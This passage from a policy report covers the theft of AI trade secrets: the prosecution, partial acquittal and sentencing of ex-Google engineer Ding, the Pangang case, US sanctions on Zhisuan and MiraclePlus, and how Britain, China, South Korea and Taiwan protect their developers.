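| 7 categories | Subjects into which prosecutors sorted those documents |
| 66 files | A separate batch that he uploaded in December 2023 |

Prosecutors treated only about one document in twelve as a trade secret. The "thousands of pages" in many headlines can refer to either the 2,425 pages or all 14,000.

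While he was copying Google's documents, Ding was looking for work in China. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. That August its chairman asked him whether Google's internal document library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once someone had left the job. The law makes roughly the same distinction, and by then he had already uploaded hundreds of documents.

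Ding spent the following winter in China raising money for Rongshu. He left the company in April 2023. At the end of May, he applied on behalf of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors told the jury that he uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

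### How Google caught him

Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed the batch of 66 files. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding was in China, while an intern scanned his badge at the California office so that he would seem to be there. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads.

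Google had a system meant to flag an employee whose badge and computer appeared in different places, but nobody noticed when this happened. Google staff testified at trial that the software tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day.

At the end of December, someone outside Google, whose identity isn't public, told the company that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. Google searched his activity logs, found the uploads and locked his laptop. He had started copying 19 months earlier. Google did detect the theft, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says, but only after the tip.

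Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents discovered that Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, got a warrant within hours and searched his home on the 6th. A week later they found more than 1,000 confidential files in his cloud account. During the home search, Ding had told agents that he took the notes "only for my career", but they had not read him his rights, so the judge kept the interview out of the trial.

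The speed of the search may have mattered more than anything that happened later in court. By the time of the search, Ding had downloaded the documents to his personal computer, and he would have been in Beijing a day later. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed them to anyone.

### The charges and the verdict

A grand jury charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced these with fourteen, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories.

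Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored the theft and he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Chhabria refused in spring 2025, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported. He held that section 1831 requires only that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical. An internal memo about selling Zhisuan's services to public universities and city governments was enough to let the charges go to trial.

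Chhabria was much less persuaded by the argument that Ding had praised China's AI policies and hoped to advance them. He called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state and not just himself. Prosecutors would have to prove a benefit to the government, "not solely China as a country". Otherwise almost any theft by someone who moved to China to build AI could count as espionage, since the Chinese government openly wants its AI industry to grow.

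At trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers mainly argued that the documents were not trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, that Google labelled its documents inconsistently, and that some of the information was already public in patents. A defence expert found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. The government's experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

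The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January after deliberating for about three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It evidently thought Google had taken reasonable steps to protect the documents, including badges, access limits and confidentiality agreements. Another jury might be harder to persuade, so an AI developer that labels its documents carelessly takes a legal risk as well as a practical one.

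Ding's nationality was an issue throughout the case, which prosecutors brought two years after the Justice Department ended its much-criticised China Initiative. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said at a hearing in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. Prosecutors told the jury that it was no crime to leave Google to start a company in China, or to want to help China succeed. After the verdict, Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Chhabria rejected the claim.

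### Why timing decided the espionage counts

On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

The table sets what Ding did with the files beside what he was planning in China at the time.

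| When | Google's files | His plans in China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploads nearly 600 documents | Negotiates a job with Rongshu, a private start-up |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Series of uploads continues | Seeks private investors for Rongshu |
| 17 April 2023 | Period covered by the charges ends | Rongshu introduces him to investors as its technology chief |
| 2 May 2023 | Series of uploads ends | Has just left Rongshu |
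| 30 May 2023 | – | Applies to MiraclePlus for Zhisuan |
| November 2023 | – | Meets a state-owned company and a government-backed industrial zone; lists state bodies as prospective customers |
| December 2023 | Downloads the files to his own computer; uploads 66 others | Applies to a talent programme in Shanghai |

Nearly all the evidence about the Chinese state dates from the autumn of 2023, at least four months after the last upload covered by the charges. Zhisuan's prospective customers then included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a think tank under the industry ministry. In his talent-programme application, Ding promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Prosecutors argued that he must have had such a plan in mind when he copied the files.

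Lawyers often use later behaviour to prove what someone intended earlier, because thieves rarely write their reasons down. The inference is stronger when little time has passed and no other explanation fits. Ding's private job and private investors could explain every upload. At a hearing in May, Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer from Ding's dealings in November what he had intended in the spring of that year (Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*).

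Prosecutors also relied on the December download, which happened after Ding had begun courting state customers. Chhabria doubted that Ding committed a new theft by moving files he had already stolen to another device. In June, Chhabria added that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a new theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

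Prosecutors might also have charged Ding for still having the files that autumn, because the Act covers possessing a trade secret that one knows to be stolen. But the period charged in every espionage count in the indictment ended on 17 April 2023.

A later date might not have changed the outcome. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the government trade secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that, by the last months of 2023, the evidence suggested only that he wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". This part of Chhabria's reasoning is more debatable, because a state-owned company that buys a better supercomputer benefits from it, and in 2025 he had let the charges proceed partly because Zhisuan hoped to sell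 to public bodies. Still, wanting to make money from a customer is weak evidence of intending the theft itself to help that customer.

Ding's clumsiness may also have helped him. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, which does little to suggest a settled plan to serve a government. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), also point to timing and ineptitude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*.

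### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The one-day difference may matter because Ding is not an American citizen, and US immigration law treats many theft convictions with a sentence of a year or more as grounds for deportation.

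This was a light sentence for crimes that carry up to ten years per count. The engineer in ODNI's bulletin who stole missile-detection secrets got 46 months and a $100,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The secrets he stole were military, which helps explain the difference. An engineer who hoped to gain a well-funded start-up from a theft like Ding's might well accept the risk of a year in prison.

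Both sides have appealed. Ding is challenging his theft convictions (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, October), and the Justice Department wants the espionage verdict reinstated (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Prosecutors normally can't appeal an acquittal, but they can when a judge overrules a jury's guilty verdict, because a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial. That court would read the evidence in the government's favour and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted. Neither appeal appears to have been decided by early December 2026.

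The publication date matters when reading about the case. In January the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quoted an FBI official who called it the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges". Articles from before 20 August repeat this, as do some later ones. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), a translated report from October, still describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage.

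### Pangang and the difficulty of trying a state company

Ding lived in California, so the FBI could go to his house, but a foreign state-owned company is much harder to bring to court. The Justice Department spent 14 years trying to convict Pangang, a Chinese state-owned industrial group, and then abandoned the case during the trial.

Prosecutors alleged that Pangang had paid Walter Liew, a Californian engineer, to obtain DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. According to Sidley, Liew signed contracts with Pangang worth about $28 million between 1998 and 2011. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the conviction, which was the first by a federal jury under the Economic Espionage Act (Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017)).

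Prosecutors charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012. The companies first argued that they had not been properly served with a summons, and the court agreed more than once, because delivering the papers to an American affiliate did not satisfy the rules at the time. The courts' rule-makers changed those rules in 2016, partly because of this case. Pangang then claimed foreign states' immunity, and lost on appeal in 2021 and 2025.

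The judges in the 2021 ruling relied on the fact that the Economic Espionage Act defines a foreign instrumentality more broadly than the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does. The first covers any company that a government substantially controls, while the second gives a company immunity as an instrumentality only if the government directly owns a majority of it. Beijing owned Pangang indirectly. A theft that benefits a state-controlled company can therefore be economic espionage even if the company has no immunity from trial.

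The trial began on 7 July 2026. On 13 July the Justice Department dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning that it can't bring the charges again, and gave no reason. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving decades-old conduct in several countries, which is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. The government never proved its allegations against Pangang, but the dismissal is not a finding that the company was innocent.

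A future case against a state-owned AI company should go faster, because prosecutors can use the new rules on summonses and the two rulings on immunity. It could still easily take several years. If the company had stolen a model's weights, comparable models would probably be free to download long before a verdict.

### Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which became law on 5 January 2023, gave the US government a way to act against trade-secret theft without a trial. The president must report to Congress at least once a year on foreign people and organisations that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The report can also name those who significantly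 support such a theft.

Once the president has named an organisation, he must impose sanctions on it unless he waives them in the national interest. According to the text on the official site govinfo, he "shall impose 5 or more" measures from a list that includes freezing property and banning American investment. He also has considerable freedom over whom to name.

The Act went unused for more than three years, until the State Department applied it on 24 February 2026 to a Russian exploit broker, a business that buys and sells ways of breaking into software. The department listed one individual and two organisations, according to MLex's *US announces sanctions under IP theft law*. Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, had already pleaded guilty to selling stolen hacking tools to a Russian broker. American courts could punish Williams but had no practical way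 to try a buyer in Russia.

The department took the same approach after Ding's conviction. On 19 October it put sanctions on five Chinese entities: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. The Treasury's listing, which Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces, shows these measures against the partnerships:

- a freeze on all their property under American jurisdiction, and a ban on nearly all transactions with them
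- a ban on loans above $10 million a year from American banks
- a ban on foreign-exchange transactions under American jurisdiction
- a ban on payments through the American banking system
- a ban on significant American investment in their shares or debt

These five sanctions are the minimum, and the freeze accounts for most of their effect, since anyone barred from dealing with a company at all can't lend it money either. The government has allowed certain transactions needed to wind down existing business until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). Officials did not list Ding himself. The Act applies only to foreign persons, and he had American permanent residence, which probably puts him outside it.

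The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, theft that took place on or after 5 January 2023, the date of the Act. That period includes only the last four months of the main uploads, and Ding did not incorporate Zhisuan until October 2023. The company is therefore easier to describe as a beneficiary than as a thief. Yet the defence told the jury that Ding had never used the files, and prosecutors did not show that Zhisuan's product contained anything from them. Chhabria's finding that Ding meant Zhisuan to benefit does not prove that it did.

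The public case against MiraclePlus is weaker. The State Department's stated reason is that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, but MiraclePlus gives every start-up it accepts the same deal, $300,000 for 7 percent. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had deceived MiraclePlus by naming a Google vice-president as a referee and setting up a fake email account in the vice-president's name. But Ding also said at a MiraclePlus event that his company would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, and an investor who heard that from a recent Google engineer ought to have asked how he planned to do it. The government may have evidence of what MiraclePlus knew, but it has not published any.

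China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", ABC News reported. It also promised "necessary measures" in response. The ministry answered a claim about Chinese AI in general, which the sanctions did not depend on, and did not address what Zhisuan or MiraclePlus had done.

### Comparing the responses

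A company that has lost a trade secret can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, and it doesn't have to prove a link to a government. It can ask a judge for an emergency order against using the secret and, in extreme cases, for the seizure of the thief's devices. The table compares a lawsuit with prosecution and sanctions.

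| | Prosecution | Sanctions | Civil suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt, before a unanimous jury | Officials' own judgement, which courts review deferentially | More likely than not |
| Speed | Ding: about 8 days from tip-off to search, then 32 months to sentence | Weeks in principle; 34 months after the tip-off in Ding's case | Days for an emergency order, often years for damages |
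| Reach | People in the United States or countries that will extradite them | Foreign people and companies, wherever they are | Mostly people and companies with a presence or assets in the United States |
| Whom it deters most | Employees living in America | Investors and companies that need dollars or American partners | Rival firms that sell in America |

If the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that an investor knew a founder's technology was stolen, a civil jury should find against the investor, but a criminal jury should acquit. Officials could sanction the investor on the same evidence, or perhaps on weaker evidence, and keep part of it classified. Sanctions are therefore useful when the proof comes from intercepted messages that an agency can't reveal in court. But the lower standard of proof and the secrecy also make mistakes more likely and harder to correct. The published summary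 of evidence that critics of the distillation bill want would therefore be useful here too, particularly for investors and other third parties.

Civil suits can reach foreign companies that do business in America. In 2020 a jury ordered the Chinese radio maker Hytera to pay Motorola about $765 million for stolen trade secrets and copied code, although later rulings reduced the sum. Few Chinese AI developers have comparable sales in America, or property there that a court could seize. A developer that sues must also give the defendant some information about the secret, under court protection, and may have to reveal embarrassing facts about its own security.

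Sanctions can reach further than prosecution but may do little damage. Two of the partnerships linked to MiraclePlus are renminbi funds, which probably have few American investors. The Treasury's usual rule automatically extends a freeze only to companies at least half owned by listed parties, so it would not cover the other start-ups MiraclePlus has funded on the basis of its 7 percent stakes. Foreign banks and partners may avoid those companies anyway. The main effect could be on other investors, who now have a reason to ask founders who came from Google or OpenAI where they got their technology.

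Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If so, prosecutors can do only a little to discourage insiders, and developers can do more by detecting copying sooner. These penalties are unlikely to reach an intelligence officer who stays in China. Yanjun Xu, the officer in the GE Aviation case, faced an American jury only because he had travelled to Belgium.

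## How Britain, China and other states protect their developers

American policy relies mostly on voluntary help before a theft and on prosecutions and sanctions afterwards. Other governments take different approaches, partly because they have different things to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that a few firms in the United States and China produce the most capable models. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but an American company owns it. South Korea and Taiwan matter mainly because they make the chips.

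### British advice to technology firms

Britain protects its AI developers mainly through two agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ, deals with networks and software. (It shares its initials, NCSC, with the American counterintelligence centre.) The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, deals with buildings, staff, investors and partners. Both can base their advice on secret intelligence, but they cannot order a private AI company to follow it.

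Britain's main guidance for young technology firms, Secure Innovation, was written with companies in the sector, according to NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*. In October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes security services (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agreed on five principles. A company should know the threats it faces, then secure its business environment, products, partnerships and growth. A year later the five countries adopted the British guidance as shared advice, so a start-up that opens an office in another member country can follow the same basic rules there. The version on the American NCSC's website has separate papers on travel and on checking partners, example scenarios, and advice for investors.

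Secure Innovation is general advice that a drug company could use as easily as an AI developer. NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024) lists sole traders among its intended readers. The guidance might help a ten-person AI firm decide what to show an investor, but a frontier developer needs much more detail, for example on limiting how fast weights can leave its network.

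Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, published security guidelines for AI in November 2023. ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security* explains that they cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. In the full text, on the FBI's IC3 website, the agencies warn that an attacker can copy a model by obtaining its weights or querying it. But CISA (2023) says the guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems, including companies that build products on someone else's model. The guidelines are voluntary and don't include a scale of attackers and defences like RAND's.

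Britain's newer measures mostly address the danger AI poses to everyone's networks. In March 2026 the cyber centre reported that it cost about £65 to have an AI model make a full attempt at attacking a simulated company network, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In April ministers asked AI companies to help with national cyber defence and promised £90 million over three years to make businesses more resilient (UK Government, *Call to action for AI companies*, 2026). In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) told company boards to treat cyber risk as a core business risk. These measures help AI developers as they would any company, but they don't include a plan to stop foreign intelligence services from getting model weights.

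MI5's most specific warning of 2026 went to universities. On 30 September it named the China General Technology Research Institute, which funded the research described earlier, in an alert that AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) calls unprecedented. Universities can search their contracts for the institute's name, which makes the warning much easier to use. MI5 also urged them to review their collaborations with the National Security Act in mind, according to IBTimes UK's *MI5 Issues Rare Public Alert* (2026). China called the accusation "imaginary and purely fabricated", according to Stan's *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (2026).

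### Britain's trade secret offence

The National Security Act 2023 replaced espionage laws dating back to 1911. The Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023) lists three new espionage offences, which cover protected information, trade secrets and assisting a foreign intelligence service. The trade secret offence matters most to a private developer, since "protected information" essentially means information the state restricts for its own safety.

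Under section 2 of the Act, *Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets*, prosecutors must prove three things:

- The defendant obtained, copied, recorded, kept or disclosed a trade secret.
- The defendant had no permission, and knew or ought to have known this.
- The conduct had a specified link to a foreign power.

The maximum sentence is 14 years. Unlike American prosecutors, British ones don't have to show that the owner took reasonable steps to protect the secret, only that the owner could reasonably be expected to protect it. The offence could therefore cover a valuable training method that a start-up had left on a badly secured server.

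Under section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023*, a theft is linked to a foreign power if the thief acts for or on behalf of one, and knows or has reason to know this, or if the thief intends to benefit one. Acting under a foreign government's direction, with its agreement or with money it provides for the purpose counts as acting on its behalf. The Act's list of foreign powers includes government agencies and ruling parties, so the Chinese Communist Party qualifies. Unlike American law, the Act does not expressly include state-controlled companies. Britain has no general crime of stealing a trade secret for commercial gain. The owner would usually have to sue, although prosecutors could sometimes use laws against hacking or fraud.

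An engineer in London who copied files as Ding did, with only a job at a private start-up in mind, would probably not break section 2 by copying them. But the section also covers retaining a trade secret, so the engineer could commit the offence a year later by keeping the files to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors would then face the question of whether someone who hopes to sell to a government intends to benefit it, which troubled Judge Chhabria.

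If any part of the conduct happens in Britain, section 2 applies whoever owns the secret. If all of it happens abroad, section 2 applies only if a British person or company holds the secret. A hacker in Shanghai who stole a method from a British-registered AI company would therefore commit a crime under British law, though British police would have little chance of arresting them.

No conviction under section 2 appears to be public by early December 2026. Police have used other parts of the Act, and in October they charged a member of the Royal Navy over protected information, according to Reuters' *UK police charge member of Royal Navy under National Security Act* (2026). *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (Hall, 2025), by the reviewer who reports to Parliament on how the Act is working, examined its use in 2024. The Act has applied only since December 2023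 and such investigations take years, so the short record of prosecutions doesn't show that the offence has failed.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

China's government controls people and company sales much more directly. Some of its measures rest on published law, while the press has reported others, citing anonymous sources.

| Measure | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for exporting some AI technologies | 2020 | Official text |
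| Revised counter-espionage law | July 2023 | Official text |
| Advice to AI executives not to visit the United States | March 2025 | Press reports |
| Ban on Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus | April 2026 | Government decision; the press partly inferred the reasons |
| Prior approval for foreign trips by leading AI staff | May 2026 | Press report with anonymous sources |
| Rules on Chinese investment abroad | July 2026 | Official text |
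| Exit bans for breaking technology-trade rules | September 2026 | Official text |
| Prior approval for trips by some of their relatives | September 2026 | Press report with anonymous sources |

China has long restricted private foreign travel by senior officials and by state executives with access to confidential information, as Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) notes. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now face similar limits and need official approval before going abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

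Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) reports in *怕都跑去美國？* that the measures don't ban all travel by the people concerned, and that nobody outside the government knows whether they cover every restricted employee's family.

The official rules are narrower. China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), also known as Order 841, took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export controls or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans for offences such as entering the country illegally last between six months and three years, but Article 4 sets no time limit for technology violations.

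Officials can impose the ban without going to court. They must give written reasons and say how the person can challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher suspected of leaking a sensitive method might well fall under that exception and not learn of the ban until they reach the airport.

Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, say officials may not apply Article 4 to someone just because of their job or employer. They still advise technology companies to agree with key staff before a trip on what they may discuss, and to consider whether a conversation or remote access to a server could count as exporting technology. China's internet regulator has also said the rules do not target ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

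If Song and Guan are right, Article 4 can't explain the approval system that Bloomberg described, because that system requires people to get permission even if they haven't broken any rule. Article 33 of the 2023 counter-espionage law is a more plausible basis. It allows the state security ministry to keep a citizen in the country for a period, even without a previous violation, if it believes that the person might endanger national security or seriously harm national interests once abroad. An employer might also collect passports after an informal request from officials, which would leave the employee with no written decision to challenge. No official text that sets out the approval system for private AI staff appears to be public.

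### Chinese counter-espionage law and warnings

The 2023 law also widened the definition of espionage to include obtaining documents, data or other material "related to national security and interests" for a foreign organisation, even if they are not state secrets. The law does not define those interests, so an AI company can't easily tell whether its training records or unpublished test results qualify. Companies are also responsible for their own precautions against spying, and the authorities can designate key organisations, which have stricter duties to train and supervise their staff. The law covers all industries, but officials can readily apply it to AI.

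Since August 2023 the Ministry of State Security has also warned companies and citizens about spies through a public account on the messaging service WeChat. The warnings are official but not in themselves legally binding. Earlier in 2023, state security officers raided the consultancy Capvision, which connected paying clients with industry experts, and state television accused it of helping foreigners obtain sensitive information. US officials warn American chip specialists about the same kind of paid consulting.

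In March 2025 Chinese officials reportedly advised AI executives in private against visiting the United States because they feared data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. These worries resemble America's, and they extend to the use of foreign models. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays a September report that China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude, which would have sent Chinese users' data to an American company. The evidence for the check is a press report, and no official finding appears to have followed by early December.

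### Control over selling or moving a company

A foreign company can also get an AI developer's secrets and staff by buying it. China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore company with Chinese roots, in April 2026. According to InternetUA, the deal was worth $2 billion, and the Chinese government made Meta undo it. The government's motive is less certain, but ABC News wrote that the deal had "apparently" aroused concern about the transfer of advanced technology.

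The case shows that a Chinese founder can't necessarily escape Beijing's control by moving the company's headquarters abroad. Since 2020 China has required export licences for certain AI technologies, including some for recommending content and for interacting with users. Moving a research team to Singapore could count as an export if its members take such a technology with them. Song and Guan therefore advise companies to check several sets of rules before they relocate a core team or change owners.

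China's government added another control on 1 July 2026, when its rules on outbound investment took effect. They cover the whole course of an investment and supervise some kinds more strictly than others, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). The rules apply to investment generally, but they give officials another chance to examine an AI company setting up abroad. Officials have also reportedly told AI companies not to take American money without clearance, according to The Next Web, though this instruction is known only from the press.

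### Lists of protected technologies in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan publish lists of technologies that need special protection and punish people who take them abroad. Both lists concentrate on industry and cover AI mainly through chips.

South Korea's industry minister designates "national core technologies" on the advice of a committee. These technologies include advanced memory chips and methods for stacking them, which makers of AI processors depend on. A company that developed such a technology with public research money needs the minister's approval to export it. Other companies must notify the minister, who can stop the export. Companies that hold a listed technology must also restrict access to it and sign confidentiality agreements with their specialists.

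Since July 2025, people who leak a South Korean core technology abroad have faced at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million). Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew someone would use the technology abroad, whereas before they had to prove that this was the defendant's purpose. In early 2026 legislators extended the separate crime of espionage, which had covered only spying for enemy states (in practice North Korea), to spying for other foreign countries.

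South Korean courts have punished such leaks severely. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. Ding got less than a year, but prosecutors never showed that he had passed Google's secrets to anyone.

Taiwan's list of "national core key technologies" includes making chips at 14 nanometres or below, which covers the processes TSMC uses for leading AI processors. In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to create two offences for stealing trade secrets involving these technologies. Stealing such a secret for a foreign state, or for an organisation it controls, carries five to twelve years in prison. Stealing one to use it outside Taiwan carries three to ten years, even if no government is involved.

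Taiwanese prosecutors brought the first case under these provisions in August 2025. They charged three current and former TSMC engineers with taking secrets about the company's two-nanometre chips to help Tokyo Electron, a private equipment maker from Japan, which is friendly to Taiwan. The case suggests that prosecutors will use the law to protect an industry from any foreign rival, even one with no link to China.

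Taiwan also limits travel, but only to mainland China and only for people who work on a listed technology with substantial government funding. They need permission to go, and this requirement can last up to three years after they leave the job. China's new exit rules create a further risk for them. Beijing considers Taiwanese people Chinese citizens, and Reuters reported that a senior Taiwanese official was particularly concerned about the new wording on export controls. A TSMC engineer on a family visit might therefore be unable to leave China if officials there accused them of breaking Chinese technology rules.

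### How the systems differ

| | Britain | China | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to protect | The company, then a court applying a general definition | Ministries, using lists and broad terms such as "national interests" | The industry minister, using a published list | The government, using a published list |
| Duties on companies | Mostly voluntary advice | Binding, with some reported informal orders | Binding for listed technologies | Binding mainly for government-funded work |
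| What staff may not do | Take or keep trade secrets for a foreign power | Break technology-export rules; reportedly, travel without approval if they hold top AI jobs | Take listed technology abroad without permission | Take listed secrets for use abroad; visit China without approval in some funded jobs |
| Known results | No public conviction for trade secrets | No public count of travel bans or of leaks they prevented | Convictions, including for memory chips | A first prosecution in 2025 |

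Prosecutors in South Korea and Taiwan don't have to show that a thief meant to benefit a foreign government, the requirement that defeated the espionage charges against Ding. They need only show that the thief knew or intended that the technology would be used abroad. The evidence that Ding copied files while negotiating a job in Beijing would have strongly supported a charge under such a law, but only if Google's technology had been on the list of protected technologies.

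Relying on officials to describe each protected technology is a serious limitation for AI. Chip processes take years to develop and stay valuable for years, so officials have time to describe them, but a new training method might be public or out of date before a committee agreed on the wording. Britain's general definition covers a method or a weights file as soon as it has commercial value and meets the other conditions, but a company may not know until a trial whether a court agrees. None of the four systems appears to name model weights as something a developer must guard to a set standard, though the EU's Code of Practice comes closer.

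China's travel limits are the strictest of these measures on staff, but they can't stop someone from sending a message abroad, and some methods can be described in a few sentences. The limits probably work better at keeping skilled people from joining foreign companies. China's leading developers publish many of their models' weights, so staff and unpublished methods are a larger share of what they have left to protect. Bloomberg's September report suggested that the limits could make ambitious specialists choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. If many leave before they become important enough to need permission, China will lose people it trained without any theft or rule violation to investigate.

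## Keeping research open: publication, foreign researchers and export licences

American policy has favoured open science for forty years, while China limits travel by its leading AI researchers. Openness attracts skilled people to American laboratories and lets others check their work, but it also gives foreign states useful knowledge that they don't have to steal. Frontier developers now publish selectively and employ many foreign researchers. Since June 2026, they have also known that the government may demand a licence before those researchers can use a new model.

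### The rule for fundamental research

President Reagan set the policy in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Some officials had wanted to stop Soviet scientists from learning so much at American universities. But in 1982 a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson had concluded that open scientific exchange accounted for a very small part of the technology the Soviet Union was obtaining, far less than spies and equipment purchases did.

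NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The government may restrict how scientists conduct or report fundamental research it funds only if it classifies the research or a statute allows the restriction. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks.

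The policy suits a university laboratory with a federal grant. A professor there can explain a new training method to a Chinese doctoral student without an export licence, because export rules exempt fundamental research, which its authors must intend and be free to publish. But if a company sponsors the work under a contract that lets it veto publication, the research no longer counts as fundamental, and the student may need a licence to see any controlled technology involved.

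A frontier developer mostly pays for its own research, so NSDD-189 hardly applies to it. The directive does not protect a company researcher who wants to publish, or give officials a way to stop one who is about to publish something dangerous. Officials can seldom classify the research either, because the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data and some patent applications are exceptions. One experiment may produce both a paper and a trade secret, and the company's managers decide afterwards which results belong in which.

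Export law also treats published information more leniently than private information. A company might need a licence to email a controlled method to one engineer in Beijing, but generally would not need one to post the same method publicly online. This protects scientific debate, but also lets a developer avoid some controls by publishing its work.

### Why developers publish less

Companies' share of AI papers has fallen since about 2020. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded work grew from less than 2 percent of papers in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020. The share then fell by 14 percent, which would leave it at a little under 10 percent. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which counted papers with at least one industry author at five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, also found a decline after a peak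 between 2018 and 2021.

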